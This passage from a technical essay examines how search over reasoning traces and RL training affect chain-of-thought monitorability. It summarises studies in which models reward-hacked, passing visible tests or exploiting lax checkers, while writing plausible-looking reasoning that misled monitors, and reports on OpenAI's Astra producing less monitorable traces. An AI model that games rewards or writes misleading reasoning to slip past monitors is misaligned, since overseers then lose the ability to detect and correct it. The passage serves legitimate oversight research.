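The bound is much weaker when a program selects at every step. For an agent that takes 200 actions and chooses each from four candidates, it is 200 · log 4, or about 277 nats, compared with about 1.4 nats for choosing among four complete runs. The worry about an outer search therefore applies most strongly to long-running agents that select each action by its predicted result. No such bound holds for a planner that considers actions the model would never propose.

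A search that stays close to the model is reassuring only if the model's own traces are safe. Hubinger and colleagues allow, as an exception to their claim about myopic predictors, that a predictor may take power-seeking actions if it is predicting an agent that would take them. A search can then find and favour text containing such actions. Reinforcement learning can also make goal-directed behaviour common before any search begins. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* accepts systems that call a language model many times, but warns about using reinforcement learning to make the underlying model more capable. The bounds give some support to this ranking of risks because they limit what selection among whole traces can add to a model, but not what training has already put there.

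Keeping only the traces that pass a check amounts to conditioning the model on passing. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can condition a predictor only on observations, such as a camera image of a diamond in a vault, and not on the diamond being there. Selection also has a milder form of this problem, because a search can require that a program pass its tests but not that it be correct.

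### What a selected trace shows an overseer

People and automated monitors often read the reasoning trace to judge whether an answer is sound. With a search, the trace they see may not explain why the system returned that answer.

If 40 of 64 traces reach the same answer, a program that uses majority voting returns that answer and may display one of the 40 traces. The displayed trace shows one route to the answer but doesn't show that the other 24 traces disagreed. Removing it from the vote would not have changed the result.

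How the program picks the displayed trace also affects what an overseer sees. Suppose that 5 per cent of the traces behind the winning answer show that the model guessed. A random choice will display one of them 5 per cent of the time, and a scorer that gives higher scores to confident, tidy text will almost never display one. There is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the 40 traces reveals a guess, so if the discarded traces are kept, an overseer who can read them all will usually see that evidence.

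The effect on a monitor depends on what the scorer reads. Let o be the final output and z the reasoning before it. If the score depends only on o, and the program breaks ties at random, the selected traces satisfy

q(z | o) = p(z | o).

Selection by unit tests, or by a vote that displays a randomly chosen trace, puts no direct pressure on the reasoning text, because among traces with the same output, the reasoning has the same distribution as in single samples. Suppose the scorer is a pass-or-fail test that every cheating program passes, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of cheating traces in single samples. The monitor will also catch 80 per cent of them after selection, but it may miss more cheating in total, because selection can make cheating more common.

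This guarantee no longer holds if the scorer reads the reasoning. If it ranks traces with explicit references to cheating lowest, the cheating traces that the search keeps will mostly be those without such references. The monitor will then catch a smaller share of the cheating, even though the model has not changed. Many reward models and all process reward models score the text of the trace, so this applies to much of the guided search described above.

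Search does not change the model's weights, so removing the selector restores the original distribution. If the model is trained on the selected traces, however, its weights change, and the preference for reassuring text can persist in every later sample even without the selector.

### Traces that become less informative during training

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, examine how training affects what a monitor can learn from a trace. They prove that reading the trace as well as the prompt can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I). Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between the trace and the property of interest, such as whether the output cheats, given the prompt. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

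They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO on three tasks that each offered a way to cheat:

- In the MBPP programming tasks, the model could write code that passed two visible tests but not a hidden third.
- In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In Lean4, the model had to translate a theorem into a formal language, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even an empty one.

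Another Qwen model read the prompt and the trace and judged whether the output would cheat.

Anwar and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues for the finding that training a model against a monitor can teach it to write misleading traces. In their own experiments, models also learned to do this with the task reward alone, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply on BigMath and Lean4. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made its accuracy worse on all three tasks. On MBPP, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then returned to cheating once its traces misled the monitor.

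This seems to conflict with the guarantee for selection by output alone, because the ideal optimum of training with an output-only reward, p·exp(r/β), would also leave the reasoning behind any given output unchanged. Real training can depart from that optimum, as the results on pass@k showed. Part of the drop may also occur because the monitor recognises honest solutions better than cheating ones. Its overall accuracy would then fall as cheating became more common, even if the traces behind each kind of solution stayed the same. The examples of genuine-looking reasoning suggest that this doesn't explain the whole drop, but the monitor's catch rate on cheating outputs alone would be clearer evidence.

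Anwar and colleagues also tested a remedy that rewards traces for making the model's own output easier to predict. A separate language model then rated how fully the traces explained the answers, from 0 to 4.

| Training reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and predictable output | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

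The remedy gave the highest ratings on every task and largely prevented cheating on MBPP and BigMath, but only reduced it on Lean4. The middle row shows a problem with such ratings, because rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor on MBPP and BigMath made its traces look more complete while the monitor became less accurate.

The experiments used hints or examples to make cheating easy to learn, so they show that traces can degrade in these ways but not how often this happens in large models.

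### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI provides evidence from a much larger model, Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The Astra system card reports that monitors reading only the model's traces detected less with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long traces of similar length, the gap largely closed in three test environments but remained in two others. In those two, Astra sometimes justified an answer as if it had reached it independently, although a change the testers made had influenced it.

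OpenAI found that monitorability generally improves as reasoning traces get longer. A search that selects traces by total log-probability favours short ones, so it may return reasoning that is harder to monitor, although OpenAI did not test this.

Astra also follows instructions about the form of its reasoning more often than earlier models, which makes its traces less trustworthy as evidence. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on an earlier study in which reinforcement learning reduced this ability by more than a factor of ten, but in Astra the ability increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, and is "fairly confident" that significant direct grading of the traces was not involved. If so, Astra is a second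 case in which traces became less useful without direct pressure on their text.

A later OpenAI study, as described by Inc. Russia, links less transparent reasoning to greater capability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. It also says that a model's ability to alter its trace does not prove that it intends to deceive. In some of the study's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding detection.

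Reading the trace doesn't always help a monitor. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could see the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports the opposite result in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-6.2 Astra, as the monitor, missed 19 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of cases nor the cause, so the result is hard to generalise. The institute suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots. The monitor may also have judged a violation harmless because the trace was plausible, which would be a particular concern for a search that selects plausible traces.

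OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. OpenAI already monitors Astra's actions as well as its reasoning traces. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether reasoning behind attempts to subvert safeguards would be detectable, as part of a four-month project inside OpenAI.

Grading traces puts direct pressure on them, and in some of OpenAI's earlier training runs, the language models that graded outputs could see the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not damage monitorability, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that guidelines OpenAI published on 29 September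 2026 recommend that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not address a deployed selector that reads traces or later next-token training on the traces it selects.
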